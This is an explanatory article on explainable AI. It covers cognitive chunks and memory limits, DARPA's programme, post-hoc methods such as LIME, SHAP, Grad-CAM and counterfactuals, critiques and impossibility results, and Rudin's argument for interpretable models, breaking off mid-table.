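# Explainable AI: turning model computation into units people can reason with

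## What explainable AI aims at, and what a cognitive chunk is

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make an AI system's processing understandable to its operators. Operators are the people who act on a system's output or direct the system, as distinct from the developers who built it. They include clinicians who read a risk score, fraud analysts who decide whether to block a payment, and people who plan drone missions. The field mainly studies machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to past examples. Nobody writes down the rules that such a model follows, so even its developers have no ready explanation of them.

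A modern neural network computes with millions or billions of numbers, but a person can reason with only a few items at a time. A language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is small by current standards, yet reading one parameter every second without stopping would take more than 220 years. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) treats shortness as a necessary condition for an explanation that people can interpret, because people can read and remember only so much text. Any usable explanation therefore has to compress the computation, and most of the field's disputes are about what to compress it into and what information is lost.

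### What a network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An imaginary fraud detector, for example, receives 30 numbers about a card payment, such as the amount, the hour and the distance from the cardholder's home. The first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. It does this 64 times, each time with a different set of weights, and the 64 results are called the layer's activations. In symbols, h = max(0, Wx + b), where h is the list of activations, x the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of constants. A second layer does the same to h, and a last step combines the second layer's 64 activations into a fraud score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the scores fit past cases.

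Even this toy network has 6,209 weights and constants. Suppose an analyst sees a score of 0.91 and asks why. One complete answer would list the 128 activations for this payment and the 6,209 numbers that produced them and the score. The list would be correct, but the analyst couldn't use it. The seventeenth activation in the first layer might be 2.38, but it has no label, and its effect on the score depends on all the later arithmetic. It may not represent any single concept either. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that only a small fraction of a network's neurons have a single meaning, and that many respond to several unrelated concepts. An analyst who knows fraud thinks of "two countries within an hour" as one fact, though the network may spread it over dozens of activations.

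### Chunks in human memory

Psychologists call such a unit a chunk. The idea comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), which distinguishes chunks from bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. If immediate memory held a fixed number of bits, people would remember far fewer items when each item carried more information. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, each carrying about 3.3 bits, for a total of about 23 bits. A word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so a 23-bit limit would allow only two or three words, but people can repeat about five. The span falls only from about nine items for binary digits to about five for words. Miller concluded that the number of chunks limits immediate memory, almost regardless of how much information each chunk contains.

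The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are nine items when read one by one, more than most people can repeat with confidence. Someone who knows the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA has only three items to remember and can spell out the nine letters from them. The grouping depends on what the person already knows. In an example from *New Information Is Easier To Learn When Composed of Familiar Elements* (Rea, 2015), people have more trouble recalling BIC, IAJ, FKI, RSU and SAF than FBI, CIA, JFK, IRS and USA. The two lists contain the same fifteen letters in the same order, except that the first F has moved to the end.

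Miller called this regrouping recoding, and gave the example of someone learning telegraph code. A beginner hears each dot and dash as a separate item, later hears letters, then words, then whole phrases. The psychologist Sidney Smith tested recoding with binary digits. A string of 18 is too long for anyone to repeat after one hearing, but grouping the digits in threes and renaming each group as a digit from 0 to 7 turns 101000100111001110 into 504716. Smith taught such schemes to 20 people for five or ten minutes. Everyone's span for binary digits rose, but by less than predicted, because people missed part of the next group while they were still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error.

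That shortfall matters for explainable AI because a new vocabulary of units saves memory only once the translation is nearly automatic. An operator who has to stop to work out what "feature 212" means is in the same position as Smith's ten-minute learners.

The estimate of seven chunks has not held up well. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, puts the limit at about three for adults who must attend to all the items at once, and prints an email in which Miller recalled that he had known in 1954 of a running memory span of only about four. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, give a limit of three or four items or well-learned chunks. Some researchers still defend a figure near seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments on the discrepancy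 and attributed part of it to differences in what each side counts. They argue that when people see coloured squares for a fraction of a second and must remember them, one unit of capacity goes to the operation the person is carrying out, so a count of remembered squares leaves it out. If they are right, an operator weighing a recommendation has less capacity for its explanation than a pure memory test would suggest.

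Writers on explainable AI mostly still cite seven plus or minus two. The exact figure makes little difference to their strongest example, from *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), in which a person sees a million-pixel image at once as a single recognisable thing but has to read a table row with 500 columns one variable at a time. The limit may not carry over directly from memory research, because participants in memory experiments have to recall material after it is taken away, while an explanation usually stays on the screen. The limit restricts how much a reader can relate at one moment without looking back. A list of ten rules that an analyst can check line by line may therefore be usable even when a single rule with ten interacting conditions is not.

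### Chunks as units of explanation

The term entered the theory of explainable AI through Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who define cognitive chunks as the basic units of an explanation. Their complaint was that researchers judged interpretability by a feeling of knowing it when they saw it, which gave no way to compare, say, a model that uses few input variables with a model that uses few example cases. They proposed to describe every explanation by its chunks, and asked five things about them:

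- Form: are the chunks raw inputs, derived concepts that mean something to an expert (such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases), or prototypes, meaning typical whole cases?
- Number: how many are there, and does the tolerable number depend on their form, given that one prototype holds far more information than one input variable?
- Structure: do rules or hierarchies reduce what a reader must process at one time? An explanation can define a new unit out of raw ones and then continue in terms of the new unit.
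- Interaction: do the chunks simply add up, or does the effect of one depend on another, and do people find some combinations more natural than others?
- Uncertainty: how well do readers understand the probabilities that come with the chunks?

Doshi-Velez and Kim offered these as hypotheses to test in experiments that vary one factor, such as the number of chunks, and hold the others constant. They also tied chunks to expertise. A clinician who already groups autism and ADHD as developmental disorders may treat them as one chunk, while a layperson treats them as two. Counting the chunks in an explanation therefore requires knowing what its reader already knows.

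*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a simulated user who works with explanations given as either rules or weights on input variables. The simulation stores each piece of an explanation as a memory chunk, such as a record pairing the attribute "alcohol" with the value 10. The simulated user recalls a chunk more readily if it has come up often or recently and matches the current cue. Such a model could in principle predict which format will overload users on a given task, before any trial with people.

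Wu and colleagues look for chunks inside the network instead. They regard a large part of the interpretability problem as cognitive, and propose that a network's activations, like sensory input, contain recurring patterns that a person could learn to treat as wholes. They define a chunk mathematically as a small region of activation values, over some subset of the neurons, that the network repeatedly returns to. To find the chunk for a word such as "cheese", they average the activations over every occurrence of the word and keep the neurons that stay close to their average. When they imposed such chunks on a network, its output shifted towards the associated concept, so the patterns play some part in the computation. This does not show that every recurring pattern matches a concept people already have.

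### The aims of DARPA's programme

In May 2017, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a four-year research programme on explainable AI, described in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019). DARPA defines an explainable system as one that explains its rationale to a human user, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and conveys how it will behave in future. The last requirement is the most demanding, because the user needs a mental model, an internal picture of the system good enough to predict what it will do in cases the user has not yet seen.

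The programme's documents, including Gunning's (2016) slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, repeatedly describe two example users. One is an intelligence analyst who searches a huge store of images, video and text using a system that flags items of interest, such as two trucks at a loading site. Many flags are false alarms, and the analyst must decide which to report and which to pursue. The other user directs autonomous vehicles, such as drones, through a series of missions. The system explains its behaviour in a review after each mission, and the operator uses this to decide which tasks to delegate to it next time. The analyst therefore mostly needs reasons for single recommendations, while the operator needs to understand how the system generally behaves.

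The programme expressed these needs as six questions from the user to the system. The first two, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", concern one decision. The next three, "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?", need answers that cover cases that have not come up yet. The sixth, "How do I correct an error?", requires a way to intervene, an aim Gunning qualified with "perhaps". A list of the variables that mattered most to one output answers at most the first question.

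DARPA foresaw three technical strategies. In deep explanation, researchers would modify deep neural networks to learn more explainable features, or train another network to generate explanations, much as a captioning system describes a photograph. In the second strategy, they would build interpretable models, whose structure people can follow, such as short lists of if-then rules. In the third, model induction, they would treat a finished model as a black box, vary its inputs, observe its outputs, and infer a simpler model that approximates its behavior. Eleven teams developed such techniques and interfaces for presenting the results, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

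The strategies were based on the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, with deep networks as the most accurate and least explainable models and decision trees at the opposite end. Gunning and Aha call their graph of this trade-off notional, and it plots no measurements. Some researchers reject the idea altogether.

### Why readable steps were not enough

Explanation in AI is older than deep learning. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s, diagnosed bloodstream infections using rules its developers had written by hand. On request, it could show which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Its steps used terms physicians already knew, but systems of this kind did not solve the problem of explanation, because an explanation needs more than familiar chunks.

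Gunning and Aha judged that early rule-based systems only summarized their inner workings, which was not a sufficient explanation, and were too brittle for the complexity of the real world. A trace records which rules fired, but not the medical reason a rule holds, the strategy behind the order of the questions, or the kinds of patient the rules don't cover. GUIDON, a teaching system built on MYCIN, needed separate rules before it could explain diagnostic strategy to students. A long trace also includes every step, even when the reader wanted to know about only one. The units in these old systems were legible, but the systems had no way to select among them to answer a particular person's question.

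### Distinctions that the debate depends on

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful, plausible, or easy to understand. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. An explanation can have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose the fraud detector has learned to raise its score for one brand of payment terminal because that brand was common among past frauds. The explanation "large purchase abroad at night" would be easy to follow and plausible to any analyst, but false. "Terminal of brand X" would be just as easy to follow and would seem odd to the analyst, but it would help them find the fault. The printout of activations and weights is faithful, but nobody can understand it.

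A formula from Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, shows how easily the properties slide into one another. It scores explainability as

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I),

where Nᵢ is the number of chunks that go into the model, Nₒ the number in the explanation, I the strength of interaction among them from 0 to 1, and the three weights sum to 1. With 30 inputs, equal weights and no interaction, an explanation of three chunks scores about 0.46 and an explanation of one chunk about 0.68. As a rough index of ease that has some logic. But the formula has no term for faithfulness, although Islam and colleagues list fidelity and comprehensibility as separate properties in the same paper, so a false explanation in one chunk beats a true one in three.

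Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Suzuki and Wang define a completely faithful explanation as one that would let a suitable program compute, for any input, the probabilities of the model's outputs to any desired precision. Few explanations for operators attempt this. Most are local, meaning that they cover a single output, such as the rejection of one loan application. A global explanation describes the patterns that a model follows in general. An explanation can be faithful for one application and badly misleading about the next, so many local explanations do not automatically give an operator a sound mental model.

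Audiences also differ in what they need to know and how much time they have. A developer hunting for a bug has days and knows the architecture. A regulator wants to know whether the system as a whole meets a legal standard, and a person whose loan the bank refused wants to know whether to contest the decision or what to change. An operator usually has a case to deal with and little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside with the work of a scientist who can study a model's output for hours. They add that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

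### The main views and what divides them

DARPA's strategies have since grown into rival positions. One is that any model can stay as it is, because a separate procedure can produce a post-hoc explanation, often an input attribution, which scores how much each input variable contributed to an output. Opponents argue that for important decisions people should build inherently interpretable models, whose working steps a person can read. Researchers who study the insides of networks hold that a trained model already contains meaningful units, internal features joined into circuits, and that researchers can find and name them. Another position, which language models have made possible, is that models should explain themselves in words. Two more positions start with the user. One is to fit each explanation to the person and task, and the other is to have operators check the output itself and spend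 less effort on how the model reached it.

Four questions divide these views. The first is whether a model's concepts have human counterparts. The search for internal features depends heavily on the answer, since a familiar name for a category that people don't have would mislead the operator who relies on it. The second is whether an explanation can be both faithful and short. This matters most for post-hoc methods, while advocates of interpretable models hope to avoid the conflict by keeping the model itself short. The third is whether explanations improve operators' decisions. That is a matter for experiments with people, and a true, brief explanation might still not improve a clinician's judgement. The fourth is whether anyone can measure how well an explanation meets operators' needs, when counting rules or collecting satisfaction ratings is so much easier.

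## The view that any model can be explained after the fact

Post-hoc explanation, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects for high-stakes decisions, is attractive mainly because it doesn't require giving up accuracy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compares its post-hoc method with an earlier one that requires developers to rebuild and retrain an image classifier. The rebuilt classifier made errors on 33.4% of images, compared with 30.4% for the original, which Grad-CAM leaves unchanged.

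Several post-hoc procedures treat the model as a black box, so a bank can apply them to a model it has used for years or bought from a supplier. The explanation also doesn't have to use the same features as the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a text classifier may compute with numerical encodings that mean nothing to a person, while its explanation can use ordinary words. Whoever designs the explanation can therefore choose familiar units and limit their number.

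### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a curved surface looks nearly flat from close up. A model's behaviour may be far too complicated to summarise in general, yet a simple formula may describe it well for inputs that closely resemble the case in question. To explain why a classifier filed a post under "atheism", LIME proceeds as follows:

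1. It rewrites the post as a list of words that are present or absent. For a photograph it uses patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted or patches greyed out.
3. It submits every copy to the model and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
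5. It fits a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from the presence or absence of each word, counts errors on heavily weighted copies most, and allows at most K words in the formula.

Each chunk in a LIME explanation is a word or an image patch with a positive or negative weight, and K is the maximum number of chunks. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to ten in most of their experiments and to six when they asked crowd workers to compare two classifiers. On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one output of a random forest, which in this case combined the votes of 1,000 decision trees.

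To test whether the explanations were faithful, LIME's developers trained classifiers that used at most ten words from any product review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This is a good result, but the test was easy because the classifiers were simple enough to understand without LIME.

The more persuasive evidence comes from faults that LIME exposed. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on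 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 participants mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. Helping people find a planted fault does not show that explanations improve their decisions about real cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, since every patch is sepia. And if the model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear formula will be faithful. Another problem is that LIME fits its formula to a random sample of altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME's results that users should not overlook.

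The altered copies, such as a photograph with grey holes, also resemble nothing in the training data, and models can be confidently wrong about such inputs. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a classifier of handwritten digits that classified random noise with 91% confidence. They also cite earlier work in which this gap between altered and real inputs produced innocuous explanations for biased classifiers, a serious problem for anyone who uses LIME as an audit. To correct for this, they estimate how typical each copy is of the original data and multiply the model's output by that estimate, so that unusual copies count for less. This improved LIME and two similar methods in their experiments.

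### Shapley values: dividing a score among the inputs

Users of LIME must choose σ, K and the distance measure, and different choices can give different weights. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, replace these choices with a rule for dividing a total among its contributors.

Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a score of 90 on the basis of two facts, a high income and a low debt. With neither fact it would give 40, with income alone 60, and with low debt alone 50. The task is to divide the 50 points between 40 and 90. How much income adds depends on whether the debt figure is already there, so the rule averages over both orders:

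| Order | Income adds | Low debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Low debt first | 90 − 50 = 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

For any number of inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where F is the set of all inputs, v(S) is the score with only the inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always one half, as in the table.

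In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) made this rule the basis of SHAP, a family of procedures for explaining single outputs. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all express an output as a sum of contributions, and proved that only Shapley values give such a sum with three properties. The contributions and the starting value must add up to the model's output. A missing input must contribute nothing. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its contribution must not fall. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or last property. Lundberg and Lee worked out how to weight the altered copies so that LIME's regression returns Shapley values.

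The guarantee depends on what it means for an input to be absent, since most models cannot run with missing inputs. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output over cases that share the values in S. That average is hard to estimate, so software often fills in the missing inputs with values from other cases, as though the inputs were independent. For the fraud detector with 30 inputs, this could combine a purchase 9,000 kilometres from home with the cardholder's own postcode, the same kind of unrealistic case that causes problems for LIME. The detector's inputs also have over a billion subsets, so the software must generally sample them or use shortcuts specific to one type of model.

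Each chunk here is an input variable with a number of points, in the same units as the score. Chunks that add up are about the easiest kind to combine, but the addition can hide how the model works. In the loan example, income alone adds 20 points and low debt alone adds 10, yet together they add 50. The extra 20 is an interaction, present only when both facts are, and the Shapley rule splits it equally, so income contributes 30 points and low debt 20. A second model, with no interaction, scores 70 with income alone and 60 with low debt alone, and its contributions are also 30 and 20. A loan officer who discovers that the debt figure is unreliable might subtract 20 points and expect a score of 70. That is right for the second model, but the first would return 60.

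Shapley values also don't shorten the list of inputs, because each input gets its own value. If a model has thirty inputs and the screen shows only the four largest values, those four no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

### Heatmaps: showing where in an image the evidence lies

Methods for images mark regions because a single pixel is not a useful unit. Many begin with the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. A map of the gradient at every pixel is detailed but noisy, and it can look almost the same for "cat" and "dog" in a picture that contains both.

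Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a later stage of the network. Image classifiers of this type slide many small pattern detectors across the picture, and each detector k produces a grid of activations Aᵏ that records where its pattern occurred. Grad-CAM first calculates how strongly each grid affects the score yᶜ for a class c such as "cat", by averaging the gradient over the Z cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

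Grad-CAM then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its αₖ, and sets negative totals to zero, because those cells probably belong to other classes. The result is stretched over the photograph as a coarse heatmap, which has 14 by 14 cells for the VGG-16 network. Selvaraju and colleagues also combined the heatmap with Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network and gives crisp outlines. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

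In a heatmap, the chunk is a region of the image, and the viewer has to name it. This worked well when Selvaraju and colleagues examined a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that the classifier was using gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. But a heatmap shows only where the evidence is. A bright patch over a head might mean hair, a face or a surgical cap, and a viewer who names it wrongly gets no warning.

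To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered parts of each image in turn and recorded how much the score changed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement with these changes was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Both versions of Grad-CAM did better than Guided Backpropagation, but agreement was weak for all three.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the output

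Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, doubted that a layperson could ever hold a large network's logic in working memory. They proposed instead to give people information they could act on. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. This answers DARPA's question "Why not something else?" more directly than a list of the inputs' contributions does.

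To find such a statement, software holds the model fixed and searches for an altered case x′ that gives the desired output y′ and stays as close as possible to the real case x. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

and raises λ until the output is near enough to the target. The distance d largely determines what the user reads. Wachter and colleagues tried several versions on a small network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. A plain squared distance, corrected so that race could only be 0 or 1, suggested earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were between 2.4 and 3.7. They then added up the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of that variable. This kind of distance favours solutions that leave most variables alone, and the earlier grades stayed as they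 were. One student would have received an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. For a Black student, the statement was that the prediction would be average with a score of 33.5 instead of 28 and if the student were white.

The unit in a counterfactual explanation is a changed fact, with its old and new values, and one or two are usually enough. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by running the altered case. But each counterfactual describes only one way to get a different outcome, and there may be many. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race had no effect on the decision. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Their method also doesn't model cause and effect, so it can raise an applicant's income while keeping their job and working hours the same.

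### Do the explanations depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model. Such heatmaps can look convincing because they outline the object in a photograph. In the first of two tests, the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. If the heatmaps stay the same, the method cannot show what the network has learned.

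Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the positive and negative signs within it became scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM had scored highest in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison with covered images, so the same method did well on one reasonable test and failed another.

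Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures of the randomisation test to the choice of task. When a picture contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so an accurate map would look much the same before and after randomisation. They built tasks in which they knew what an accurate map should highlight, such as paired photographs of an espresso and a baboon where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on this task because it marked only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the randomised networks.

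Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults in the randomisation test. The test rewards low similarity between the two maps, so a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. Randomising the later layers also leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers do not respond to a stretch of lake, the later ones cannot either, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank both times and the test will penalise it for the similarity. When Binder and colleagues tested the maps by blurring parts of the images instead, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients.

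Given these replies, the randomisation tests are a poor way to rank methods. But the requirement that an explanation of a model depend on the model, which motivated the tests, still holds, and Yona and Greenfeld accept it. The debate has since moved to language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that debates over attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on some words more than others, resemble the earlier ones over heatmaps.

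### What a reader can infer from an attribution

Binder and colleagues remark that different explanation methods often give noticeably different scores for the same output. Some of this is error, but some arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and its score averages 40 over all applicants, peaks at 72 for an income of £55,000 and falls to 70 at £60,000. For an applicant on £60,000, the Shapley value of income is +30, because the score is 30 above average. The gradient is negative, because a slightly higher income would lower the score. Both are correct, but the applicant would be wrong to conclude from the +30 that earning a little more would raise the score.

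Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attributions that are complete, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of baseline cases. The attributions must also be linear, meaning that when the model is a plain sum of separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The reader wants to know how the model behaves near one case, for instance whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. Call the reader's chance of correctly recognising a rise the specificity and the chance of correctly recognising a fall the sensitivity, each for the model on which the reader does worst. Then

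specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so reading the attribution guarantees nothing better than a guess.

The proof relies on the attribution's dependence on an average over the baseline. Changing a model's behaviour only for applicants far from the one being explained shifts that average, and the right change can give the attribution any value. A model whose output rises with the input near the applicant can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls there, and no rule that uses only the attribution can tell them apart. The argument requires only a baseline that includes some distant cases and a type of model flexible enough to allow such changes, such as a neural network.

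These may be worst cases that ordinary training never produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of eight standard datasets. They varied one input at a time around real cases to see how the network's output changed, then compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and whether an input mattered locally. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

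The result matters in practice because people do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. The theorem does not rule out all post-hoc explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times with altered inputs, which is itself a post-hoc method. A gradient also reliably answers questions about very small changes. A general-purpose score fails when people use it for questions it was not built to answer.

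### Overlapping inputs

Another difficulty arises when inputs carry much the same information, as income and debt-to-income ratio do in lending data. Two models can then predict equally well while one relies mainly on income and the other on the ratio. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be at once faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The four-line proof considers two equally good models that rank two inputs in opposite orders of importance. A faithful ranking has to differ between the models, a stable one has to be the same for both, and a complete one can't leave the two inputs tied.

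Caraker and colleagues found that retraining the model changed some input rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. If income and debt ratio overlap strongly, for example, each might rank first in about half of the retrained credit models. The reason in a bank's refusal letter would then depend on the random numbers used in training. They propose averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where inputs are interchangeable, which reduced ranking reversals to below 1%.

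The averaged ranking suits a regulator who wants to know what lending data support in general. It is less suitable for the applicant, because the bank scored them with only one of those models, and the unstable ranking may have been the faithful one for that model.

### Suppressor variables

Stefan Haufe and colleagues have raised an objection about suppressor variables that applies even to a perfectly accurate explanation of a single model. Suppressor variables are inputs that carry no information about the target but help the model cancel noise in another input.

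Suppose a doctor wants to know the strength s of a signal from one area of the brain. A sensor over that area records x₁ = s + n, where n is electrical interference unrelated to s. A second sensor elsewhere records only the interference, so x₂ = n. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s. If s is 2 and n is 5, the sensors read 7 and 5 and the model outputs 2. If both readings average zero across patients and the inputs are treated as independent, the Shapley contributions are +7 for the first sensor and −5 for the second. The second sensor receives a large score even though its reading is unrelated to s.

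Accounting for the correlation between the inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If s and n follow bell curves of equal width, the model's average output is 3.5 for patients with x₁ = 7 and zero for patients with x₂ = 5. The contributions become +2.75 and −0.75. The gradient gives the two sensors scores of +1 and −1. A counterfactual can also mislead. A lower reading on the second sensor would have raised the output, but turning that sensor down would not affect the patient's brain.

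The objection rests on a formal criterion of correctness under which an explanation may mark an input as important only if that input is statistically associated with the target. The second sensor has no such association, but the model uses it and would predict worse without it, so an explanation that gave it a score of zero would be unfaithful to the model. No single score can both meet the criterion and be faithful to the model. Defenders of attribution can fairly say that their methods are meant to describe models, not patients. A developer knows that distinction and would be glad to learn that the model uses the second sensor, but a clinician who sees the sensor marked as important may well look for disease beneath it.

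In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reject post-hoc explanation as a way to earn users' trust. They define it as explaining one model with a second that is either unfaithful to the first or of unknown faithfulness, since a completely faithful one would leave no black box to explain. This objection is too sweeping for explanations with a narrow claim, because these can be checked. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, software can measure how closely LIME's formula matches the model on the altered copies of the input and show the user the result. A counterfactual can be checked by running the model once.

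## The view that models should be built from units people already understand

Checking a post-hoc explanation against its model can show how often the two disagree, but it can't remove the disagreement. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if the simpler model used to explain a black box always agreed with it, people could use the simpler model and wouldn't need the black box. If the two sometimes disagree, people can't know whether the explanation is right about the case in front of them. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

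A second model can also match the black box's outputs while relying on different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal record correlate with race, so an approximation can use race even if COMPAS doesn't.

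Counterfactuals avoid these problems because they describe the model's behaviour truthfully, as Sokol and Vogt (2023) note in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. Rudin still considers them insufficient for serious decisions, because people often know things that the database doesn't contain. The COMPAS score, for example, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves. To do that sensibly, they need to see what went into the score and how much each item counted.

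Rudin therefore wants people to use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### How to build a readable model

Algorithms that look for short models often minimise

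(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The CORELS algorithm solved this problem for records from Broward County, Florida, and returned three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the rules are about as accurate on these data as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. The rules are also easy to dispute, because anyone can see, for example, that the first one applies to every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record.

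A short model also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

CORELS produces a rule list, in which each rule applies only if the ones above it do not. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, so a reader can check each rule on its own, but the designers have to decide what happens when two rules conflict.

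Scoring systems replace rules with points. Doctors have written them by hand for decades. The RiskSLIM algorithm now builds them from data by searching over whole-number points between −10 and 10. Rudin reproduces a scoring system that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. The last column below applies it to an imaginary 22-year-old with no prior arrests.

| Fact | Points | This case |
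|---|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 | 0 |
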